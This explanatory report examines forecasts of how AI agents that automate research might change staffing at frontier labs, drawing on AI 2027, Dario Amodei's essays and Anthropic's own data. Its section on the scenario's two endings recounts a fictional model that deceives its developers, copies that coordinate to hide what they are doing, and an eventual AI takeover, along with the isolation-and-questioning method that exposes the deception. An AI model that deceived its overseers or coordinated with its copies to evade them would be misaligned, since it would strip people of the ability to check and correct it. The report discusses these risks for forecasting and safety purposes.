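# Forecasts of staffing at frontier AI labs as AI agents take over research

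## What a lab's staff does and what a staffing forecast must specify

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. They sell these models and also use them to build the next ones. Part of that work goes to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human input. If agents come to do most of a lab's research, the people who do it today might leave, change jobs within the company, or direct agents full-time. The lab might also hire more researchers.

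Three descriptions of this future come up often. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), is a scenario in which a fictional lab's agents take over its research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, speaks of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a very large number of copies of a highly capable AI model working at once. Takeoff models, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), use equations to project how fast AI improves once it speeds up its own development.

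Staffing forecasts can now be checked against data. Some labs measure how much work their agents do, as OpenAI does in *Research acceleration* (2026). Headcount figures show how many people each company employs from year to year. Anthropic has also used its personnel data to study its own workforce.

### The jobs in a frontier lab

According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on the automation of AI research, research scientists and research engineers drive the research at most frontier labs. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, find ways to run it more cheaply and put together datasets. In practice the roles overlap.

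*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work more finely. O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into tasks. The first task it lists for the occupation closest to AI researcher is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Because this description is so broad, Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

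A hypothetical project illustrates the phases. A team suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if its training data held more worked proofs. Someone has to choose this idea over a dozen others that need people and computing power. Someone then designs a test, such as training two small models, one with the extra proofs and one without, and a fair way to compare them. The team writes code to collect and clean the proofs and to train the models, then monitors the training runs. Small runs are little trouble, but large ones are tricky, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring them as a matter of rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. The team then analyses whether the proofs helped or whether any extra data would have had the same effect. Finally, it has to convince whoever decides the training recipe for the next full-size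 model.

Research taste is skill in choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *AI 2027* also includes the early sense that a wholly different approach might work, and the AI Futures Project adds the ability to learn from a completed experiment. The project's model treats coding and research taste as the two skills AI needs to automate research on AI software, so the boundary between them matters, but sources place it differently. *AI 2027* puts experiment design under research engineering, while Toner and colleagues assign it to scientists. A forecast that "engineering" will soon be automated therefore covers more of the job under *AI 2027*'s definition.

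Staff do evaluation and safety work throughout. They write tests of what a model can do, including things it should not do, try to provoke it into harmful behaviour, and watch for unsafe behaviour during training. Chan and colleagues count safety and security research as "AI R&D", whereas Toner and colleagues reserve the term for work that makes AI systems more capable.

Managers above the project level set priorities, divide computing power among teams and hire. Labs are also fairly large companies, with staff who build products on top of the models, sell them, answer customers, keep the accounts, negotiate contracts, raise money and rent or buy the hardware. Chan and colleagues would leave product and business staff out of any count of researchers. In its own measurements, OpenAI calls every member of its research organisation a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or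 manage projects. Figures for "researchers" at two labs may therefore cover different kinds of people.

### AI agents and the pace of research

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works on a task over many steps. If asked to find out why last night's training run slowed down, it will read the logs, form a guess, write and run a test, look at the result and try again. It may start other agents to handle parts of the job. The researcher can step in halfway or look only at the final answer.

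Epoch AI grades the range between those two ways of working on a scale from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and the person corrects and approves the result. At 5, the person has little or no part in the work. Anyone who reports that agents "do" some share of a lab's research has to choose a cut-off on a scale like this one, and a cut-off at 3 will give a much larger share than one at 5.

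The speedup in research is a separate matter. *AI 2027* expresses it as the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a lab's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a lab makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

The multiplier covers the whole process, including the time experiments take to run, so it is much smaller than the figures people quote for single tasks. A ten-week project might involve four weeks of coding and six of waiting for runs, thinking and meetings. If agents make the coding eight times faster, it takes half a week and the whole project takes six and a half weeks. If all the lab's projects look like this one, the multiplier is about 1.5, even though the uplift in coding is 8.

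The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of turning computing power into performance. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to these methods and the other half to more computing power, so a multiplier of 1.5 would speed up overall progress by roughly a quarter if computing power kept growing as before. The multiplier is also a relative speed. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year, and the multiplier then jumps to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but in the example *AI 2027* gives, it might halve only five to ten times before the lab ran out of improvements.

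The definition does not determine how many people the lab employs. A lab at 1.5 could keep all its staff and work faster, or lay some off and continue at roughly its old pace.

### Four quantities that come apart

Talk of AI "replacing researchers" can refer to any of four things. The first is headcount, the number of people a company employs. The second is staff composition, which is how those employees divide by function, such as research or sales, and by seniority. The third is the share of work done by people rather than agents. The fourth is how much research would slow if the people left.

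A hypothetical lab has 1,000 employees, 400 of them in research, and no agents. A few years later it has 2,000 employees, and agents do 80% of its research.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Staff composition: research / everything else | 400 / 600 | 500 / 1,500 |
| Share of research done by people | 100% | 20% |
| Slowdown if the researchers left | 100% | unknown: a few per cent, or still 100% |

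Headcount has doubled, while the share of research done by people has fallen by four fifths. The number of researchers has risen by a quarter, but researchers have gone from 40% of the staff to 25%. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the lab is hiring more than ever or that machines have taken over its research.

The arithmetic behind the 500 researchers is worth spelling out, because most disagreements about staffing are disagreements about one of its terms. Count research in units of what one person gets done in a year without agents. Then

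researchers needed = total research × share done by people ÷ output per person.

If a lab has 400 researchers and each does one unit of research, it does 400 units in total. If it later has 500 researchers, each still doing one unit directly, and agents do 80% of the work, the researchers' 500 units are 20% of the total. The lab then does 2,500 units, more than six times as much as before. If the total had grown only threefold, to 1,200 units, the researchers' 20% would be 240 units, and the lab would need 240 researchers instead of 400. With agents at 80%, total research must grow fivefold for the lab to need as many researchers as before. The agents' share alone is therefore not enough to forecast whether the lab will hire or cut staff, because that also depends on how much its total research grows.

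The share of work done by agents is also hard to measure. One can count tasks, hours, lines of code, or the amount of text that models produce. OpenAI adds up the running time of its agents, converts it into eight-hour workdays, and compares the total with the workdays of its staff. This is a sensible measure to track, but an agent that runs for eight hours may complete a week of human work or make no progress, so the agents' share of hours may differ from their share of results.

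Nor does the share reveal how far the lab still depends on its people. If the remaining 20% includes every decision about which experiments to run, and agents are hopeless at those decisions, research stops when the people leave. If agents would make the same decisions only slightly worse, hardly anything changes. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, builds a definition of full automation on this quantity alone: fire all the technical staff of the leading AI company, and its technical progress slows by less than 25%. (Cotra calls the threshold arbitrary.)

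Cotra also names three points along the way. At "adequacy", AI can make some progress without people, however slowly. At "parity", losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", research would go faster without the people. Farming has not reached even adequacy, despite all its machinery. The harvest would fall by 100% without farmers, and probably by well over 90% without tractors. These losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. For the same reason, subtracting the agents' contribution from a lab's total output would not show what the lab would lose without its researchers.

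### What a forecast has to commit itself to

A usable staffing forecast specifies a date, whether it covers the research staff or the whole company, and how it measures the agents' share. It must also predict what will happen to the work that agents cannot yet do, which experts disagree about. Toner and colleagues found that participants in their workshop talked past each other because they pictured automation differently.

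In the most dramatic of these scenarios, each improvement in AI helps to automate the next piece of research, until human involvement drops towards zero. In a second, agents also do more and more of the work, but the gains from this end early. In a third, some activities, perhaps choosing whole research programmes or running data centres, are hard to automate and slow everything else, so people stay closely involved. In a fourth, progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, so people remain central even if research goes very fast. Any of the four could include a year in which agents do 80% of the work, but they differ in what the remaining 20% consists of and whether new human tasks keep appearing.

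Some models do not forecast headcount. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, people work only on tasks that AI has not yet automated, and the modeller sets the amount of human labour. Such a model can show what a given amount of labour would achieve, but not how many people the lab will want to employ.

Headcount is also a slow and ambiguous signal. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, since each person gets more done with AI help. The number of researchers could then stay high, or rise, for as long as progress is limited by something only people can do, such as setting the overall direction. Headcount could also stay steady if automation comes quickly, because, as Toner and colleagues point out, agents could sideline employees before the company changes its hiring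 and firing. A lab whose research staff stays at 500 might therefore need them more than ever or hardly at all. Funding and the job market also affect headcount.

Records of how researchers spend their days would help distinguish these cases. Chan and colleagues propose software that logs how many hours each researcher spends on the research itself, such as writing code or interpreting results, and how many on instructing agents, reviewing their output and diagnosing its errors.

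## The lab in AI 2027, month by month

*AI 2027* follows one lab through the shift that such records would show. At the start, its researchers do their own work with some help from AI. A year later they spend their days managing agents, and a few months after that most of them have nothing useful left to do. The scenario gives dates and numbers for each step, so readers can check whether its claims about staff are consistent.

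### The authors and their confidence

Five people wrote the scenario and published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it more readable.

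The forecasters wrote AI 2027 in order, starting with what they expected in the months just ahead and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. Along the way they ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a situation as it unfolds, and took comments from more than 100 people. Separate supplements explain most of the numbers.

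The authors describe the scenario as their best guess at one of many possible futures, and say they aimed for accuracy. They have also had to correct a common misreading of the title. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were somewhat later, meaning they thought it more likely than not to arrive after 2027. Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder, the scenario's name for an AI that can do any coding task the lab's best engineer does, faster and more cheaply. The authors have since revised their dates.

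The forecasts in AI 2027 are much less certain from 2027 on. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and AI 2027 says events could plausibly go about five times faster or slower than it describes. Nearly all the striking claims about staff concern this later period.

### OpenBrain's staff from early 2026 to September 2027

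The lab is an invented company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. It trains a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. The main stages look like this:

| Date | AI R&D progress multiplier | Copies of the main model | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | no figure | Give Agent-1 small pieces of work and manage it closely |
| January 2027 | 3 | no figure | Every researcher manages a team of AIs |
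| March 2027 | 4 | 200,000 | Engineers stay on to manage teams of agents |
| June 2027 | 10 | 250,000 | The best researchers give high-level feedback; most other people cannot contribute |
| September 2027 | 50 | 300,000 | Staff barely follow the work |

*AI 2027* gives a figure for OpenBrain's size only in a passage about security, which describes the company's defences in early 2026 as typical of a fast-growing tech company of about 3,000 people. It puts around 5% of the staff on the security team, which would be 150 people. Agent-1 can recall more facts than anyone and quickly solves well-specified coding problems, but it is bad at long tasks, even simple ones. *AI 2027* compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

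By January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, but its research taste is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists, so people choose the research that agents carry out.

OpenBrain also lets only a small group know what Agent-2 can do. The group includes government officials and 200 OpenBrain employees: 140 who work on making models more capable, 25 in security, monitoring and control, 15 who test for dangerous abilities, 10 executives, and 10 alignment researchers, who try to make sure that models have the goals their developers intended. If the company still has about 3,000 employees, about one in fifteen knows what its best model can do.

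Meanwhile, OpenBrain pays people to record themselves solving long tasks, so that Agent-2 can learn from the recordings. AI 2027 estimates that this work is equivalent to 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour, or $4 billion a year. These workers outnumber OpenBrain's employees by almost seven to one, but a count of the lab's staff would probably leave them out.

Agent-3, a superhuman coder, arrives in March. OpenBrain keeps its engineers anyway, because managing teams of agents takes skills that Agent-3 lacks, such as research taste. Research taste is hard to train into a model because there is little data on it and it takes a long time to learn whether a research decision was good. By April, people need several days to double-check one day of Agent-3's work, so the company has Agent-2 help supervise it.

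In May the US government requires a security clearance for everyone who works on the models. Most employees get one quickly. The company sidelines or fires some who are not American, some whose politics look suspect, and some who sympathise with AI safety and might therefore leak information. AI 2027 calls the loss of staff "only somewhat costly", because agents already do much of the work.

In June, most people at OpenBrain "can't usefully contribute anymore". Some don't notice and do harm by micromanaging their agents, while others watch the performance figures climb. The best researchers have stopped coding but still contribute taste and planning. Many of their ideas are useless, however, and the agents immediately reply with a report showing that they tried the experiment three weeks ago and that it looked unpromising. These researchers burn themselves out working in shifts around the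 clock to keep up, because they know their work will matter for only a few more months.

The agents now have their own subdivisions and managers, like a company inside the company. Agent-3 also starts to advise the leadership on how to divide resources and handle the government. Executives are reluctant to defer to it at first, but their reluctance fades as its short-term advice turns out well.

In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version that is better than the company's typical employee. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, even without counting its speed or the number of copies. AI 2027 compares OpenBrain's staff to its board of directors, because both are formally in charge of an organisation whose daily work they can hardly follow.

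### 1.5 million coders beside 3,000 employees

In March, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. That comes to

50,000 × 30 = 1,500,000

top coders working at human speed. The company had about 3,000 employees a year earlier, so there are roughly 500 of these coders for every employee.

This number depends heavily on how a superhuman coder is defined. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement on how fast AI improves after March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) require that the lab be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must also finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the lab's top coder. A lab that meets this standard has the equivalent of 30 × 30 = 900 human-speed coders per researcher. In a footnote, they add that 50,000 is about 30 times the number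 of researchers they project for OpenBrain in 2027. This implies about 1,700 researchers and, at 900 coders per researcher, again about 1.5 million human-speed coders.

The total is only rough. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, about eight copies of Agent-3 work together as one superhuman coder, but 200,000 copies and 50,000 coders imply only four copies per coder. With eight copies per coder, the total would be 750,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland also concede that, because agents do not sleep, one could call them 60 or 100 times faster than people instead of 30, which would raise the total to between 3 and 5 million. By any of these estimates, there are hundreds of agent coders for each employee.

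The superhuman coders speed up research surprisingly little, raising the multiplier from 3 in January to only 4. AI 2027 attributes this to bottlenecks and to diminishing returns from extra coding. As in the ten-week project described earlier, faster coding doesn't speed up the other steps, such as interpreting results and deciding what to try next. Researchers do that work, so it makes sense that OpenBrain keeps its people in March despite having 1.5 million coders.

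### Can the remaining people be worth half the pace?

AI 2027 estimates that removing all of OpenBrain's human researchers in June would slow research by 50%. The multiplier would drop from 10 to 5, which is still higher than in March, when the lab had both its people and its agents.

OpenBrain has now passed parity by Ajeya Cotra's criteria. Losing the agents would cut the pace by 90%, from 10 to 1. Losing the people would cut it by 50%, which is still well above Cotra's 25% threshold for full automation.

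The 50% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the June passage. About 3,000 people working alongside 1.5 million AI coders make up 0.2% of the labour, and most of those people contribute nothing. In the online summary of AI 2027, the human researchers "sit back and watch the AIs do their jobs". If research progress were proportional to labour, losing them would have almost no effect on it.

The claims can still be consistent if the agents are short of judgement rather than labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland have some data on how much judgement matters. They asked eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everybody is as good as the best person there and one where everybody is as good as the median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster in the first version. Better choice of experiments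 alone accounted for a factor of 3.25.

Suppose that in June the best people choose OpenBrain's experiments, and that without them the agents would choose with the taste of a median researcher. Losing those people would then slow research by 69%, to 1/3.25 of its former pace. For a slowdown of 50%, a factor of 2, the agents' taste would have to lie between that of the median researcher and that of the best. This fits the rest of the story, in which AI is at the 25th percentile in January and matches the best researchers in August.

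So the number is possible, but it looks high for the people AI 2027 describes. The calculation relies on eight guesses and assumes that human choices steer all the lab's experiments. In the June passage, the agents run huge numbers of small experiments and report the results upwards, while people spend most of their time trying to keep track. If people steer only part of the research, their choices there must be worth far more than a factor of 2 to account for half the total pace.

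The 50% also has an odd consequence for individual researchers. If the lab's roughly 1,700 researchers would produce one unit of research without AI, the lab now produces ten in the same time, and five of those depend on people. If the people who still matter are about as numerous as the 140 capabilities researchers in the January group, each of them adds as much as 60 researchers would on average without AI. On these numbers the lab should be willing to pay those 140 almost anything, while the other 1,500 or so add nothing to its research, a split that an average over the whole staff would hide.

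The May dismissals are easier to reconcile with the June figure. If people account for half the pace and the company loses a tenth of them regardless of ability, it should expect to lose around 5% of its speed, which could reasonably count as "somewhat costly". But the clearance rules select people by nationality and politics, and the damage could be much larger if they happened to remove a few of the best researchers.

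A few people are worth this much only briefly. Between March and September, the number of copies multiplied by their speed grows 2.5-fold, but the multiplier grows 12.5-fold, so most of the gain must come from better models. According to AI 2027, getting much above a multiplier of 25 requires AI that chooses experiments better than any person could. OpenBrain reaches 25 in August, so its engineers, who were necessary in March, are no longer needed for research about five months later. If events went five times slower, which AI 2027 considers plausible, the same change would take about two years, and the company would have time to adjust its hiring.

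### Who still decides in the two endings

In September, OpenBrain's alignment team finds signs that Agent-4 is deceiving the company. Someone leaks the team's memo to the press, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after intense protests by employees. By this time the staff contribute almost nothing to the research, yet they can still embarrass the company and block the replacement of its chief executive, an influence that a forecast based only on their research output would miss.

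The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. About ten alignment researchers face 300,000 copies of a model that is better at research than they are and thinks 60 times as fast. Many copies of Agent-3 help them, but Agent-3 cannot reliably tell a good solution from one that only looks good, so the work depends on the researchers' own judgement. They keep writing urgent memos, which the company ignores.

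Humans keep their formal authority after they lose control. In mid-2028, the next model, Agent-5, still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the people in charge almost always accept its recommendations. By late 2029, leaders and managers still hold their positions and perform what AI 2027 calls "a charade of doing their job". In 2030, the AI kills almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain vets and hires several dozen outside alignment researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. The enlarged team isolates older copies of Agent-4 and asks each one the same questions about its research. Because the copies can no longer coordinate, they contradict one another, and the researchers work out what Agent-4 has been hiding. This gives the leadership enough evidence to shut it down.

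The company keeps growing after that. In November 2027 the president effectively closes the advanced AI projects of the five leading American rivals, and their leaders and many of their staff join OpenBrain. By January 2028, hundreds more alignment researchers have arrived. The company adds these people because it has stopped trusting its AI and needs humans to check it. A lab's demand for staff therefore depends on how much its leaders trust the agents as well as on how capable the agents are.

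The newcomers are useful only briefly, because by around the end of 2027 AI is doing all the research on capabilities. In April 2028 the technical staff sit at their screens while the AI tries to teach them its findings, and they fall further and further behind. The alignment researchers still have to judge whether the new model is safe, but the AI wrote most of the tests and arguments they rely on.

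Formal power ends up with the Oversight Committee, which now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. The chief executive consults the AI before making most decisions. In both endings, a group of at most a few dozen people keeps formal power, and the other employees have little say. The endings differ in whether the AI follows the committee's orders.

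### Headcount, commercial staff and jobs elsewhere

OpenBrain never announces a mass layoff. AI 2027 describes dismissals only over security clearances. It gives no headcount after early 2026, so readers can't tell whether the company has 2,000 employees or 10,000 when most of them stop being useful.

This is partly deliberate. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the multiplier against a hypothetical OpenBrain that uses no AI help and whose research staff keeps growing at its past rate. They chose this baseline because a company compared with its actual workforce could raise its multiplier just by firing people it no longer needed. They therefore allow for slower hiring and dismissals without predicting either.

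AI 2027 contains two reasons why a lab might keep people it does not need, although it does not draw the connection. The first is secrecy, because many of OpenBrain's most valuable methods are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and an employee who leaves can take them to a competitor. The second is that salaries are small next to the cost of computing power, on which OpenBrain spends $40 billion in 2026. At a hypothetical $1 million per person, 3,000 employees would cost $3 billion. Headcount might also not have caught up, a possibility that Toner and colleagues raised, since only about three months pass between March, when engineers are needed as managers, and June, when most people are not needed.

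The scenario has even less on commercial staff. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, so it presumably employs people to sell its models, negotiate contracts and support customers. The statement that most people at OpenBrain cannot usefully contribute would literally include them, but every example that follows is about research. Agent-3-mini is better than the typical employee and is good at remote work of all kinds, which suggests that many office jobs at the company are at risk by July 2027. But a product that sells this well could also create more work for the sales team, and the scenario gives no basis for judging which is more likely.

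*AI 2027* is more definite about hiring in the rest of the economy. In late 2026, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil because AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches. People who can manage teams of AIs and check their output earn a great deal. By July 2027, companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers, while consultants who help businesses adopt AI are doing better than ever. In October, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created some new jobs, and unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year.

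Demand for workers changes in a similar order inside and outside the lab. It falls first for people who write code to someone else's specification, and rises for those who direct agents and check their work. Inside the lab, the second group also loses its value within months. AI 2027 covers programmers elsewhere in less detail, and never says whether OpenBrain stops recruiting juniors in 2026.

### The 2026 successor

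In July 2026, the same team, the AI Futures Project, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*. Its subtitle is "Plan A" because it describes what its authors think should happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander calls it a "wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

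That makes it a poor guide to staffing at a lab that nobody slows down, because limits on AI progress would change how many researchers a company needs and how long they remain useful. The authors recommend those limits but don't predict them. Kokotajlo and his coauthors had published no newer predictive scenario by late November 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's list of posts, so their 2025 account of OpenBrain is still their most recent month-by-month forecast of what happens to a lab's employees.

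## What lab leaders expect of the "country of geniuses" and of automated researchers

The heads of real labs have given dates for some of the events in *AI 2027*, but they have published much less about what would happen to their employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, introduced the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on the good AI could do. His definition is almost entirely about the AI. *AI 2027* applies the phrase to OpenBrain's agents in June 2027, when most of the company's people stop being useful.

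### The definition and the figure of 50 million

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a second long essay published in January 2026, repeats the 2024 definition in full. Amodei uses "country of geniuses" to summarize what he calls powerful AI, a model with the abilities below. The right-hand column adds what each ability would mean for the people at a lab.

| Part of the definition | What the model can do | Consequence for people |
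|---|---|---|
| Ability | Outthink a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including programming and mathematics | Few researchers, if any, would be better at their own job |
| Tools | Use whatever a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet | The model can give people directions as well as take them |
| Autonomy | Work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary | Someone sets the tasks and answers the questions |
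| Copies | Run as millions of copies on the computers that trained it, separately or in teams | Someone may have to supervise them, but Amodei does not say how many people that takes |
| Speed | Take in information and act roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a human | An hour spent waiting for a person costs 10 to 100 hours of agent work |

Amodei describes powerful AI as having no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He adds that slow software or the physical world may delay it.

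The 2026 essay also uses a larger number. Amodei asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should make of it. He does not explain where the 50 million comes from. A million copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed would do as much as 10 to 100 million people, and 50 million falls within that range. But Amodei also gives the country a tenfold advantage in speed, which would bring the total to the equivalent of 500 million people. The number conveys scale in a thought experiment and is not a forecast of how many agents a lab will run.

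Even a million copies would mean 200 per employee in a hypothetical lab with 5,000 employees, equivalent to between 2,000 and 20,000 human-speed workers for each employee. OpenBrain has about 500 AI coders per employee in March 2027, when it still needs its engineers as managers. Amodei's definition is compatible with a lab where 5,000 people direct the agents, one where the agents direct the people, or one with almost no human staff.

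### From writing code to building the next model

Amodei says that some of the strongest engineers he has met at Anthropic now hand over almost all their coding to AI. Anthropic's leaders have said that its model Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, gives a measured figure of more than 80% for May.

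The 90% figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines that go into the company's production codebase. The 80% is also conservative, because Anthropic fails to trace some of Claude's lines and counts code from other automatic tools as not written by Claude. Neither figure measures the share of research that Claude does, since a lab could automate all its code-writing without changing who chooses the experiments and interprets the results.

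Amodei goes further. He writes that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that the company may be one to two years away from having one generation of AI autonomously build the next. Counting from January 2026, that would be between early 2027 and early 2028, though he allows that powerful AI could be considerably further off. Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

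On Ajeya Cotra's scale, a model that builds its successor without help has reached adequacy but may still be far from supremacy. If a model needed a year to produce a successor alone and six months with the researchers' help, the lab would want to keep its researchers. Amodei's forecast therefore implies that people become optional, though they could still be useful.

Favaro and Clark expect that once Claude's code is as good as human code, people will stop writing code and only review it. If AI development then becomes "substantially automated", which they consider the likely course, people will set research directions, judge results and build systems for checking whether they can trust the AI's output. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If AI develops its successors entirely by itself, Favaro and Clark expect people to play a much smaller part and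 work mostly on oversight.

These expectations imply different work, and probably different people to do it, but it is less clear whether they imply fewer people. A group of 100 people who do the work of 10,000 might be a large lab after layoffs, a small lab that never had to grow, or one of fifty such teams in a lab that kept all 5,000 employees and now does the work of 500,000.

### Does the remaining 10% expand?

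Amodei illustrates the well-known argument that automation leaves people plenty to do with the example of farming. Better ploughs made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job, which made the remaining parts more valuable, and the number of farmers may even have kept rising. When machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the other 10%, and so produce ten times as much with the same labour. Farm employment fell steeply only after machines did nearly everything, and by then people could find work in factories.

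The hypothetical lab with 400 researchers illustrates the argument. When agents did 80% of the work, it had to do five times as much research to keep all 400 employed. When agents do 90%, it has to do ten times as much, or 4,000 units a year instead of 400. If it has only enough computing power to run experiments for 2,000 units, it needs only 200 researchers.

Labs probably want extra research more than farms' customers wanted extra food. People eat only so much, whereas a lab that improves its models faster can overtake its competitors. Labs are also buying computing power, which will let them use more research. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing power, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, though part of that will go to serving customers.

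The argument also holds only if people keep doing the remaining 10%. If the next model automates half of that, the lab must double its output again to keep 400 people busy. With 99% of the work automated, it needs 100 times its original output. With 100% automated, they would have no research to do, however much the lab grew.

This is hard to see coming because output per researcher keeps rising, from 1 unit to 10, then 20, then 100, and is highest just before the lab stops needing its staff. Rising output per person, and the high pay that may go with it, is therefore poor evidence that a job will last.

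At Anthropic, much of the work left for people is checking and directing AI. Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that human attention limits what agents can achieve, and that employees are turning to "meta-work", which means monitoring agents and building tools that make the agents' work visible. For now, this supports the idea that the 10% expands, because each extra person who can check code lets the company use more of it.

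But Anthropic is automating the checking as well. A version of Claude now looks for bugs and security flaws in every proposed change before it goes into the codebase. When the company ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, so human reviewers still have a lot to catch, though less than before.

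Research judgement might be the last part of research that people hand over to AI, and the evidence on it is mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

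The researcher had chosen badly at each of these moments, which made a good score easier to get. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. In spring 2026, then, Claude could often improve on a researcher's mistakes but seldom on a good decision. A lab in that position still needs its best researchers but has less use for those who often choose badly. Favaro and Clark suspect that AI may acquire research taste, as it has acquired other skills it once lacked.

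### Why Amodei expects lasting job loss

Amodei's 2024 essay was mostly about AI's benefits. In 2025 he warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and in his 2026 essay he explains why he would bet "pretty strongly" against the usual recovery in jobs. He is writing about the whole economy, but his reasons apply especially to AI labs.

AI companies deliberately look for tasks their models fail at and train the next model on them, which Amodei writes often closes the gap within months. Other new machines usually leave some awkward step to people, such as loading the raw material, and people keep that work for as long as the machine cannot do it. A lab's researchers are well placed to notice where agents fall short on research, and they know how to turn a failure into training data. The last 10% of their job may therefore be automated sooner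 than the last 10% of a lawyer's.

AI also covers a much wider range of mental work than earlier machines did. A displaced farmer could learn to run a factory machine, but an AI that can do research is likely to be good at the other jobs displaced researchers might take. This makes it less likely that a lab will find its researchers something else to do. Oversight is the most likely exception, because people may want a human to do it even when an AI could.

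Amodei also observes that AI has been advancing from the lower end of ability upward, going from a mediocre coder to a very strong one. Inside a lab, that would hurt junior staff first. The company would change whom it employs before it changed how many, so total headcount would be a late indicator. The speed of AI's progress makes adjustment harder, since people and employers are slow to adapt.

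Economists usually reply that people can still find work when machines are better at everything, as long as they specialise in whatever they are least bad at. Amodei doubts that this holds if the productivity gap is large enough. If AI is thousands of times more productive, even the small cost of dealing with a person may exceed what the person contributes. The speeds in his definition show how this could happen in research. At 100 times human speed, an agent that waits one hour for a researcher's answer loses the equivalent of two and a half 40-hour weeks. It can do other work while it waits, but the lab has a strong incentive to design the process so that the agent never has to ask.

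Amodei accepts that the 10% left to humans expanded with earlier technologies, and the shortage of reviewers at Anthropic suggests that AI research went through a similar phase in 2026. He disagrees about how long the phase lasts. If each new model halves the human share of the work and a new model arrives every six months, a lab has to quadruple its research every year to keep the same researchers busy, and few organisations could do that for long.

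### Reassigning employees, or paying them anyway

Amodei's essay devotes only a few sentences to what companies should do for their own staff. He suggests that in the short term they can stave off layoffs by finding creative ways to reassign people. In the long term, companies that have become vastly more valuable may be able to pay employees "long after they are no longer providing economic value". He wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic was considering options for its own employees and would share them in the near future, but the essay does not describe any of them.

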